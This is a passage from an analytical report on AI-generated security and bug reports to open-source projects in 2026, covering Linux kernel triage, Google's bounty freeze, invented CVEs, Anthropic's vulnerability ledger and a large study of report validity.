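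Kroah-Hartman had also tried a model himself, with what he called "a really stupid prompt". It gave him 60 problems in the kernel and a patch for each. About two-thirds of the patches were right, although they needed tidying up, and the rest were wrong but still pointed to a more or less real problem. This was one informal test, by someone who could tell good patches from bad ones at a glance. Later in the year he was more critical, writing in a set of slides, *LLMs and the kernel security process*, that even the best models are wrong a quarter of the time, under the heading "The bots lie". The slides don't define "wrong", so comparing the two figures can't show whether the models got better.

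### The same bug from many people

The Linux kernel's private security list was getting five to ten reports a day by March 2026, up from two or three a week two years earlier, according to comments by the kernel maintainer Willy Tarreau recounted in Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*. Most of the reports were solid, but many described bugs that someone else had already reported.

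Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, complained about this in May while announcing a test version of Linux 7.1. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes him calling the list "almost entirely unmanageable". People on it were spending all their time forwarding reports to the right developers or replying that the bug was already known. According to the kernel's new documentation, several researchers tend to report the same AI-found bug to the list at once, often on the same day.

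One of Kroah-Hartman's slides shows a command that tells a model it is playing in a hacking contest and should write up the most serious vulnerability it finds. Another summarises a search by an unnamed "someone" that covered 200 targets in three days for $10,000 and produced 108 verified critical findings, or about $93 each. Anyone can repeat such a search, and they will probably find many of the same bugs. If ten people run the same tool on the same code and each reports the same 20 bugs, the security team gets 200 accurate reports, of which 180 are useless duplicates.

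Torvalds said the secrecy made things worse, because people who report to a private list can't see one another's reports. He also thought it was pointless. *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend* quotes him as writing that AI-detected bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret", since a hundred other people will have found them too. Under the new rule, people who find a bug with AI are to report it publicly.

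curl made a similar change in October, but it sorts reports by severity, while Linux sorts them by how the reporter found the bug. Torvalds's argument is strong for bugs that a one-line prompt turns up. It is weaker for one that took an expensive search, because the public report may then be the first that attackers hear of it. The rule also relies on reporters to be honest about using AI. When curl asked them, they soon stopped admitting it.

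The documentation now also lists what the kernel team doesn't treat as security bugs. The blog post *Linus Does Not Want Your AI Vibes in security@kernel.org* (2026) mentions bugs in kernels that are no longer supported, developer-only settings and unfinished drivers. Bugs that only an administrator can trigger don't count either, because an administrator already controls the machine. AI scanners lacked this kind of information when they reported curl's documented shortcomings as vulnerabilities, and a model can read such a list before it reports anything.

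The security team requires reporters to copy in the maintainers of the affected code, so that it doesn't have to forward everything itself, and asks reporters for a first attempt at a patch. It has also secured funding for a full-time developer to help with the list, which few projects could do. For ordinary code review, the kernel has Sashiko, an AI tool that Google developed and donated to the Linux Foundation. It checks almost every proposed patch. Even so, the developers of the networking code were taking "the brunt of the abuse", as Kroah-Hartman put it in the summary of his talk.

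### Were the Linux bugs serious?

Kroah-Hartman called the bugs "tiny things" in March. When a reporter later asked him whether Linux's security problems were getting worse, he said he saw no real increase in actual bug fixes. Kernel developers had always fixed such bugs daily, and many of them matter only on machines shared by users who don't trust one another, which are no longer common.

Microsoft's researchers had more serious results with an AI system called Codename MDASH (Zhang, 2026, *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*). Of the 59 bugs they reported, 38 had fixes in the kernel by 11 November and 33 had CVEs. The CVEs don't mean much by themselves, because the kernel project gives them out very freely. But the researchers also built eight working attacks that each give an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

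These results contradict Kroah-Hartman less than they seem to, because an attacker can use such a flaw only if they are already running code on the machine, and on most machines no stranger is doing so. However, somebody who has broken into one program on a server can use the flaw to take over the rest of the server, much as a sandbox escape completes an attack on Firefox.

### Google stops taking reports

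On 8 October, Anthropic wrote that open-source maintainers had gone from receiving mostly slop to high-quality reports. A week earlier, Google had closed much of its bug bounty for open-source software because it was receiving so many bad reports.

Google's open-source bug bounty programme started in 2022 and covers software that Google publishes, such as the programming language Go and the web framework Angular. Since 1 October it has not accepted reports of "product vulnerabilities", meaning flaws in the software itself. Google said this was because of a significant rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google still takes reports about some of its cloud software through another programme and pays for security improvements to its open-source projects through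 a third. It has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

This is the best evidence that the change was not general, because it comes from a large, expert organisation seven months after Kroah-Hartman's switch. But Google gave no numbers, and "not valid" can mean several things. Under the programme's rules, a product vulnerability must substantially affect the confidentiality or integrity of user data. A real bug that only crashes a program wouldn't seem to qualify. By that standard, curl could have called the vast majority of its November findings from Anthropic's scanner invalid, although nearly all of them needed fixing. Google may have been getting slop, accurate reports of bugs that didn't matter, or both. Markovic calls the submissions AI slop, but in the statements he quotes, Google calls them only "automated" and invalid.

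TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* names HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty among the other programmes that closed or cut back. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, stopped all its security work from 17 September to 6 October, but for a different reason. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, explains that most people who do this work for JavaScript projects are unpaid, and that the foundation wanted to show them that taking a break is fine, as curl had done in July. No emergency came up. The foundation still published 34 CVEs that September, its highest monthly total, despite closing for the last two weeks. That looks much more like curl's problem of too many real flaws than like Google's.

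### Invented flaws in the public catalogue

In the clearest case of AI slop in 2026, somebody posted 55 supposed vulnerabilities in a GitHub repository within a few days, and they received CVEs without needing a maintainer's approval. The security firm JFrog found that AI had invented 54 of them, according to *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026). Six were supposedly critical flaws in SQLite, a small database built into practically every phone and web browser. The fakes still reached the US government's vulnerability database, and one had the highest possible severity score, 10 out of 10.

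If the sender had reported these flaws to SQLite's developers, people who know the code would have read the reports. But a person can request a CVE from an organisation outside the project, and that organisation doesn't have to reproduce the flaw before issuing the CVE.

JFrog's figures describe one repository, so they can't show how common invented CVEs are. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that 93,450 CVEs had been published worldwide in 2026 by early November, and 54 is about 0.06% of that. But a fake entry can waste far more time than a fake report, because a critical CVE for SQLite can trigger security alerts at every company whose products contain SQLite. Constantin also warns that AI agents that fix known flaws automatically are the most likely to accept such entries as real. Challenging a CVE is also slow, as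 curl's dispute over its certificate bug showed.

### Poor code changes at the largest projects

In October, the Linux Foundation published the results of a survey in which 234 people who write or maintain open-source software took part. At projects with over 50 contributors, those in charge put the share of incoming code changes that were low quality or AI-generated at nearly a third, compared with an estimate of about a quarter for all projects (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). The largest projects also reported the fastest growth in submissions and the most complaints about slow reviews, and burnout had become their maintainers' main worry.

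A large team may cope better, as Kroah-Hartman said the kernel's could. But a well-known project also attracts more people who want their name on a contribution, and only a few of its members may know a given part of the code well enough to review a change.

The survey is weak evidence about security reports because it asked about pull requests, which are a different kind of submission and often come from different people. For example, curl had trouble with careless AI-written pull requests in the same months that it received good security reports. The question also grouped low-quality work with AI-generated work, so a maintainer could have counted an excellent patch written with AI. The figures are also guesses by people who were tired of the problem. Afroz and colleagues counted what projects accepted, so their study is a better guide to code changes, though its data stops in 2025.

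The answers about how people work are probably more reliable. Three in four maintainers use AI tools to help check incoming submissions. About a third of projects have a formal policy that allows AI-assisted work, and a tenth ban it. Six in ten contributors said they review AI-written code line by line and test it fully, though that is easy to claim. About one in five never mention that they used AI.

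### Why did slop fade in some places and not in others?

Nobody seems to have tested this, so any answer is an inference from a few cases that differ in many ways at once.

Rewards are the obvious likely cause of the slop. It stopped at curl after the project ended its rewards, while Google was still paying when it gave up. An AI finding costs about nine cents to produce, according to Contrast Security's figures for its own scan. Not counting their own time, somebody who sends such findings unread to a programme that pays $500 for a minor flaw would break even if it accepted about one in 5,600. They therefore have little reason to check findings before sending them.

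Linux received slop without running a bounty, and its reports improved without any change in what it paid, so rewards can't explain why the good reports began. Mozilla still pays outsiders and gets useful reports from them. Rewards probably help explain why slop persists in some places, since they keep attracting people who can profit from being right very occasionally.

Better tools more easily explain a change at many projects in the same few weeks, since the best systems improved for everyone who could pay for them. Anthropic says models went from finding under 20% of the vulnerabilities in the CyberGym benchmark at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. But having a better model didn't mean people used it well. In the REVELIO experiment, a third of a good model's claims were false when the researchers simply asked it for vulnerabilities. If the people reporting to Google had tools as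 good as Kroah-Hartman's, and he is right that those are wrong a quarter of the time, most of their invalid reports must have been duplicates or bugs outside the programme's rules.

The senders also differ. Many of the best reports to Linux, curl and Firefox came from companies with a reputation to protect, while a bounty open to everyone also attracts people without one. Nobody knows who posted the 55 vulnerabilities or what they hoped to gain.

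Requiring a working test case would have stopped the fake SQLite flaws, because nobody can write one for a flaw that doesn't exist. It would do much less about real bugs that aren't vulnerabilities, as curl's November batch showed. The requirement should therefore help Google a lot if it was mostly getting invented flaws. If most were trivial instead, Google needs something more like the kernel's list of what doesn't count. Google's update in 2027 may settle some of this, particularly if the company starts paying again under stricter rules and publishes the results.

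### Checking before sending

Evans (2026) writes in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* that researchers are using GitHub's private reporting channel at record scale. Several companies that search other people's code for vulnerabilities have therefore tried to do more of the checking themselves.

GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, tried this on six projects, using the Codename MDASH system that Microsoft had used on Linux. The projects included the image-processing program ImageMagick, the networking library Netty and the web framework Express, which had joined the OpenJS break in September. The companies cut thousands of raw findings down to 99 private reports, according to *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026).

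商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026) describes how a Microsoft model scanned the code and GitHub's security team removed the duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked each remaining finding by hand and worked out a fix before anyone contacted the maintainers. This took about two days per project. By 15 November, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached users in a release.

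An ImageMagick maintainer said it normally takes half an hour to an hour just to read and understand a security report. At that rate, the six projects needed about 50 to 100 hours in total to read the 99 reports. If the companies had passed on, for example, 3,000 raw findings, the maintainers would have needed 1,500 to 3,000 hours.

The senders spent a modest amount of time checking reports for six projects, but the time would add up over many more. If "two days" means two days of one person's time, the checking took about an hour per report. If all seven researchers spent two days on each project, it took nearly seven hours per report. Checking reports for 680 projects, the number to which Anthropic has sent reports, would take one person about six years on the first reading and more than forty on the second. Microsoft can spare that much staff time, but the work would put off most people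 who now scan open-source code as a hobby or to build a reputation.

The trial had no comparison group, and the six projects already received money from a GitHub security fund, so they may have been better organised than most. It also could do little about the work that follows a true report. A Netty maintainer said the bottleneck was now fixing flaws rather than finding them, and that fixing them depended on how much time the maintainers had.

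Other companies have published similar counts. By August, the security firm Trail of Bits had reported 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases. Projects had merged fixes for 466 of them, another 213 had a proposed fix awaiting a decision, and the remaining 1,357 had neither.

| Sender and date in 2026 | Projects | Reports | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Linux only, 11 November | 1 | 59 | 38 | 64% |
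| GitHub and Microsoft trial, 15 November | 6 | 99 | 55 | 56% |
| Trail of Bits, August | 70 | 2,036 | 466 | 23% |
| Anthropic, 2 November | 680 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The share of reports fixed falls as the number of projects rises. A team that deals with six projects can choose ones that want the help, talk to the maintainers, learn what they care about and offer patches in the form they like. Timing may also account for some of the difference, because recent reports have had less time to be fixed. The number of reports per project doesn't explain the drop, since Anthropic sent an average of seven or eight to each project and the GitHub trial sent more than sixteen.

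### Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic's reports come from Project Glasswing, through which it also gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models to search for flaws. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has found in open-source software. Until it can safely publish a flaw's details, the entry shows only a hash, a code calculated from those details, so that outsiders can later check that nobody has altered them.

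On 9 November, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, published a very critical review of the ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports Garrity's breakdown of its entries.

| Status in the ledger, 2 November 2026 | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
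| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

The 217 fixes are about 4% of the flaws that Anthropic has reported. Garrity compared them with the 37,966 findings that Anthropic says its models have made, and wrote that it "looks like a staggering failure". That comparison is unfair because the larger number includes every crash or suspected flaw that a model produced before anyone checked it, and maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about.

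Anthropic's figure for patched flaws is 629, nearly three times Garrity's. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic counts every reported flaw that maintainers have released a fix for, even if they never answered the report, while Garrity counted only the ledger entries with the status "fixed". Anthropic's figure is the better one, because the ledger's statuses must be out of date. Garrity himself has found 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic, more than the ledger marks as fixed.

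Even by that count, the backlog is growing. On 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew of patches for 97, so about 1,500 were waiting. By 2 November, about 4,460 were waiting. Between those dates, Anthropic's total rose by about 21 reports a day, while the number of known patches rose by about three a day. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four more years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent nothing else. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down as early as May.

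Garrity also noticed that the number of duplicates had risen from 2 to more than 1,600 since September. He took this as a sign that other people had found and fixed the bugs while they were still pending. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Anthropic had sent many of these to maintainers before it noticed they were duplicates, and its November totals fell when it stopped counting them.

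Most of the duplicates were probably among the reports that nobody had checked. In October, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 of those directly to maintainers who had asked for everything. In November, it put the number at 3,225. Adding the 1,654 duplicates gives 4,879, which is close to the earlier figure. If the duplicates explain the difference, about a third of the unchecked reports repeated something Anthropic had already found. These duplicates seem to have come from a single sender, unlike the ones Torvalds complained about, which came from different people.

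The 3,225 unchecked reports make up 63% of those Anthropic has sent. The company pays six outside firms to check the rest, and it describes their work as the slowest step. Nobody has yet had time to report many of the bugs that the firms have confirmed. Like GitHub and Microsoft, Anthropic has shifted some of the checking from maintainers to the sender, but maintainers are still left to check most of its reports. They may have agreed to this, as curl did.

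### What "94% valid" means

The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by November and confirmed 6,009 of them, or 94.2%. Garrity doubts this figure, partly because curl rejected 19 of the first 34 reports it assessed or published from its November batch.

The two results can both be right. The firms count a finding as valid if the bug is real, even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainers don't intend to fix it. By that standard, 91% of curl's batch was valid, which is almost as high. The 94.2% also covers only the findings the firms reviewed, about a sixth of the total, and Anthropic prioritises those that seem most serious. The figure shows that Anthropic's models seldom invent bugs in the cases people have checked, but it shows very little about how many of the bugs matter.

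KIberblick, citing VulnCheck, reports that Claude rated 91.5% of findings critical or high, compared with only 51.3% for maintainers. Maintainers have rated only some of the flaws, so the gap for the rest could be larger or smaller. A busy maintainer can't use severity ratings to put urgent reports first if nearly all of them are rated critical or high.

Garrity also points out that attackers have used only two of the 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic. He sees this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It could equally mean that maintainers fixed the dangerous flaws in time, or that most of the flaws are hard to exploit.

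Starting in January 2027, Anthropic plans to give maintainers 30 days before it may publish the technical details of high and critical flaws, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Its standard period had been 90 days. A shorter period makes sense if attackers can find the same flaws with similar models, and curl fixed its worst bug of the year in 29 days. But on 2 November, maintainers had not yet replied to 1,452 of Anthropic's reports.

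## What a study of 120,918 bug reports found

Most published figures on AI-written reports come from companies that sell AI tools or from a few maintainers who counted the reports they received. For *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) collected 120,918 bug reports that people had filed with 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026.

The researchers gave language models written definitions and had them label the reports, then inspected labels by hand and discussed them to keep them consistent. The labels for AI's role are "AI-discovered", when a model found the bug; "AI-assisted", when a person found it and used AI to investigate or describe it; and "suspected", when AI involvement seemed likely but wasn't certain.

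Another label records whether a report was valid, based on how maintainers responded. A report is valid if a maintainer confirmed the bug, and invalid if a maintainer explained why the claim was wrong or the behaviour was intended. All other reports are labelled uncertain. Valid reports can describe ordinary bugs, so these figures aren't comparable with curl's confirmed rate, which counts only vulnerabilities.

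### Who found the bug?

AI played some part in 3,000 of the reports. Such reports rose from 0.7% of the total in 2024 to 1.9% in 2025 and 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026, while the total number of reports stayed fairly steady. In 2024, five projects received 71% of the AI-involved reports. By 2026 the top five received only 22%, and 99 of the 101 projects had at least one.

In about five of every six AI-involved reports, AI only assisted. About 70% of these AI-assisted reports began with somebody running into a problem while using the software, much like reports with no sign of AI. Among the 2,084 where the researchers could tell what AI had done, it helped diagnose the problem in 56%, suggest a fix in 42% and write the report in 33%. It helped reproduce or test the bug in only 13%.

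AI-discovered reports were almost unknown before 2026. There were 23 in 2025 and 372 in the first nine months of 2026. Just over half came from reading source code, and only 14% from ordinary use. Someone whose program crashes while they are working wants it fixed and can say what they were doing, but a bug that a model found in the code may never have affected anyone.

### Complete reports can still be wrong

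Liu and colleagues checked each report for seven things: a summary, the affected part of the program, the bug's trigger, steps to reproduce it, what happened, what should have happened, and the software version and system. About half of the AI-involved reports covered all seven well enough for someone to start investigating, compared with a third of the others. Some of this gap arose because AI-involved reports were more common in certain projects and periods. Among reports to the same project in the same quarter, the gap was 8.7 percentage points. AI-involved reports were also longer, with a median of 2,573 characters against 1,636.

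The researchers describe two AI-discovered reports that show why completeness isn't enough. In January 2026, somebody sent ten security findings from a scanner running Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the project behind Browser-use, a tool that lets AI models operate a web browser. The report listed one attack scenario as "Validated", but the attack required control over a web address that the developers had fixed in the code, so nobody outside the project could change it.

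In March, someone told OpenSSL that Claude had found a backwards check in its code for RISC-V processors. The code was supposed to stop if either of two inputs was missing, but it carried on if either one was present. The reporter admitted they weren't a RISC-V expert, but a maintainer could check the claim by reading a few lines of code. A maintainer confirmed the mistake, explained that it was a copying error, and promised a fix and a test.

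Long reports can be hard to judge even when the bug is real. *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age* (Bennée, 2026) describes a report of nearly 4,000 words to QEMU, a program that runs virtual machines. The report included a purpose-built test. After reading for a while, a maintainer could work out that QEMU shuts down if somebody tampers with the data it receives when a virtual machine moves between computers. Bennée still couldn't tell whether this was critical and thought an expert in that part of the code would have to decide.

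Among reports with a verdict, 61% of the AI-involved ones were valid, compared with 51% of the others. This gap disappears when the researchers compare reports to the same project in the same quarter, where the difference is −0.37 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. AI-involved reports were more common in projects and quarters where maintainers accepted a larger share of all reports.

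When maintainers rejected an AI-involved report, they were somewhat more likely to say that it made an incorrect technical claim or that they couldn't reproduce the bug. Incorrect claims were 14 percentage points more common among rejected AI-discovered reports than among other rejected reports.

### Better verdicts and a bigger backlog

Among AI-involved reports with a verdict, the valid share rose by 4.89 percentage points a quarter, after the researchers accounted for differences between projects and in AI's role. At that rate, the share would rise by nearly 50 points over the ten quarters after the study's first. Liu and colleagues think newer models are better at discarding obvious mistakes before anyone submits them.

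But the share of the reports that maintainers left undecided rose from 43% in 2024 to 52% in the first nine months of 2026. There were also far more reports, so the number left undecided rose from about 126 to about 1,012.

Both can happen at once. Suppose a project's reports double every quarter and its maintainers can't keep up, so they deal first with the ones that are easiest to confirm.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
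|---|---|---|---|
| New reports | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Confirmed as valid | 30 | 65 | 128 |
| Rejected | 30 | 35 | 32 |
| Left undecided | 40 | 100 | 240 |
| Valid share of decided reports | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Valid share of all reports | 30% | 32.5% | 32% |
| Backlog, if nobody returns to old reports | 40 | 140 | 380 |

The valid share of decided reports rises from 50% to 80%, but maintainers confirm about the same share of all reports throughout. In the third quarter, the valid share of all reports could be anywhere from 32%, if all the undecided reports are invalid, to 92%, if all of them are valid. The undecided reports differ from the decided ones, so the 80% figure is not a good guide to the whole group.

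Some of the real backlog may be temporary, because recent reports have had less time to get an answer. About 29% of the AI-involved reports had less than 90 days of follow-up, compared with 7% of the others. This uncertainty is greatest for bugs that AI discovered.

| Reports | Valid | Invalid | Undecided | Valid share of decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-discovered (396) | 25.5% | 12.1% | 62.4% | 67.8% |
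| AI-assisted (2,508) | 32.5% | 20.6% | 47.0% | 61.2% |
| Suspected AI (96) | 22.9% | 36.5% | 40.6% | 38.6% |
| No sign of AI (117,918) | 29.2% | 27.8% | 43.0% | 51.3% |

Maintainers confirmed AI-discovered bugs 10.9 percentage points less often than other bugs reported to the same project in the same quarter. They didn't reject them significantly more often, so the low valid rate seems to come mostly from reports that nobody settled. The share of AI-discovered bug reports that are valid could be between 25.5% and 87.9%.

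Fewer than one in five AI-discovered reports got any reply from a maintainer within 30 days. Projects closed 160 AI-discovered reports within 90 days, but 96 of those had no clear verdict, and 71 had no follow-up comments. The researchers suspect that maintainers see little reason to investigate a bug that hasn't affected anyone, especially if no person is available to answer questions. Bennée gives another reason. Nearly half of QEMU's open confidential issues are in poorly maintained code, and although somebody has triaged them, probably nobody will look at them again.

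Maintainers took, on average, about half an action more on each AI-assisted report than on comparable reports, where an action is something like running a test, examining code or proposing a fix. They also asked for more information, even though the AI-assisted reports were more complete. Liu and colleagues think maintainers had to separate what the reporter had seen from what the AI had guessed.

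### Help with testing and help with writing

Mozilla had its model demonstrate each bug before an engineer saw the claim. The study comes closest to testing that idea when it compares what AI did for each report. Using 68,773 reports with verdicts, the researchers estimated how strongly each kind of help was associated with validity, accounting for the project, the quarter, AI's role, how the bug was found and how complete the report was.

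The study's results are odds ratios. The odds of something are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. If 60 of 100 reports are valid, the odds are 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5. An odds ratio of 2.25 would raise those odds to 3.375, or about 77 valid reports in 100. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

Going from 60% to 77% makes a valid verdict about 1.3 times as likely, although its odds are 2.25 times as high. George, Stead and Ganti (2020), in *What’s the Risk*, warn that people often confuse odds ratios with ratios of probabilities, which exaggerates the effect when the outcome is common. The last column below applies each odds ratio to reports that would otherwise have a 60% chance of being valid.

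| What AI helped with | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | A 60% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing and testing | 2.25 | 1.16–4.38 | 77% |
| Diagnosing the problem | 1.42 | 1.07–1.87 | 68% |
| Suggesting a fix | 1.36 | 1.02–1.82 | 67% |
| Writing the report | 1.05 | 0.78–1.41 | 61% |
| Finding information | 0.93 | 0.72–1.20 | 58% |
| Supporting debugging | 0.66 | 0.39–1.12 | 50% |

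Only the first two associations are statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The result for writing fits what maintainers said about well-written slop. But the ranges for testing and writing overlap, so the difference between 2.25 and 1.05 is less certain than it looks.

This supports Mozilla's approach but doesn't directly test it. The category includes any help with writing or running a test, even if the test didn't work, while Mozilla's harness required a working test. The study also identified these tasks in AI-assisted reports, where a person had usually found the bug, but Mozilla's model was looking for bugs nobody had noticed.

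The odds that a report was valid also varied with how the bug was found. They were 2.82 times as high for source code review as for ordinary use, and 2.78 times as high for fuzzing. AI discovered only about 3% of the bugs in the code review category, so that result mostly reflects people reading code and doesn't conflict with the poor results of Mozilla's early AI audits.

### When the reproducer is wrong

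Maintainers rejected 8 of the 34 explicitly AI-generated reproducers (23.5%), compared with 5.1% of the other reproducers. The AI-generated sample is small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

AI help with reproduction can still be associated with more valid reports, because a bug can be real even if the first test for it is bad. The larger group also includes people who used AI to improve or run their own tests. Explanations and fixes were unreliable for similar reasons. Even in valid reports, maintainers rejected or corrected about a third of the technical claims and a third of the proposed fixes, whether or not the reporter used AI.

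Liu and colleagues then followed their own advice in submitting 53 reports of bugs that AI had found by fuzzing. Each report included the smallest input that caused the failure, the commands to run and the resulting error trace. The submitters reran every test on the latest version of the software. Other members of the team checked that each test used the software as its documentation allows, because a fuzzer can cause a crash just by calling a function incorrectly. The team disclosed the use of AI in every report, and a person answered the maintainers' questions.

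When the researchers wrote up the results, maintainers had accepted 37 of the reports (70%) and rejected two, while 14 still had no clear verdict. Of the decided reports, 95% were valid. Only 26% of all the reports were undecided, compared with 62% of AI-discovered reports in the main study. However, there was no comparison group, and fuzzing finds failures that are easy to demonstrate, so the careful checking may not fully explain these results.

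In one of the two rejected reports, the failure appeared only with sanitizers switched on. Mozilla would accept that, but other maintainers may want to see the program fail without them. The second report described a weakness that the maintainers didn't think was worth fixing.

### What public bug trackers leave out

The study covers public bug reports, while most of the security reports that maintainers complained about were private. About two-thirds of the reports with no sign of AI came from ordinary use of the software, and another 6% came from trouble building or installing it. Few of these would have needed to be private, as a vulnerability report would.

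The study includes OpenSSL, but under OpenSSL's *Security Policy*, people email suspected vulnerabilities to a response team, which keeps all but the low-severity ones private until a fix is ready. For Linux, the researchers used the public tracker Bugzilla, but the June 2026 version of the kernel's *Security bugs* guidelines requires reports by email. According to an older guide from the kernel developers, Bugzilla usually isn't the right place even for ordinary bugs.

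These projects are typical in this respect. *On Categorizing Open Source Software Security Vulnerability Reporting Mechanisms on GitHub* (2025) covers 679 projects and concludes that email is still the main way to report vulnerabilities. GitHub also has a private reporting form, and the 99 checked reports that Wolf and Cochran describe were private too. A public tracker would therefore miss some of the best reports of AI-found bugs as well as a lot of slop.

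The researchers also can't recognise AI use that leaves no trace. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) examined 1,779 proposed code changes that projects had marked as slop. Only 13.9% of the contributors had disclosed AI use at the start, and another 1.6% admitted it after a maintainer asked. If people reporting bugs disclosed AI use at the same 13.9% rate, the 8.3% found in the third quarter of 2026 would mean that about 60% of all reports involved AI. That estimate is probably too high, since people who send slop have more reason to hide how they made it.

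Disclosure rules don't solve this. Hora (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, found that 48.8% of open-source AI policies require disclosure, and only 31.3% give any guidance on issues, bugs and security. GitHub's *Privately reporting a security vulnerability* describes a private form with an optional checkbox for AI assistance. All eight mainstream scientific projects in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) ask contributors to disclose AI use, but in the median project only 4.56% of the year's pull requests include a disclosure. The true rate of AI use in those projects is unknown.

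Hidden AI use could distort the comparison of valid reports. If careless people are less likely to disclose AI use, some of the worst AI-written reports will be in the group with no sign of AI, and AI-involved reports will look better than they are. The growth from 0.7% to 8.3% may also partly reflect people becoming more open about using AI.

The study also can't show that asking AI for a test makes a report more accurate. People who test their claims may be more careful in other ways, and some bugs are easier both to reproduce and to confirm. Reporters may also drop claims that fail their tests, as Mozilla's harness does. That would raise the share of valid reports without improving the model's guesses. The controlled REVELIO experiment is better evidence of cause, but it covered only memory errors in a small set of programs.
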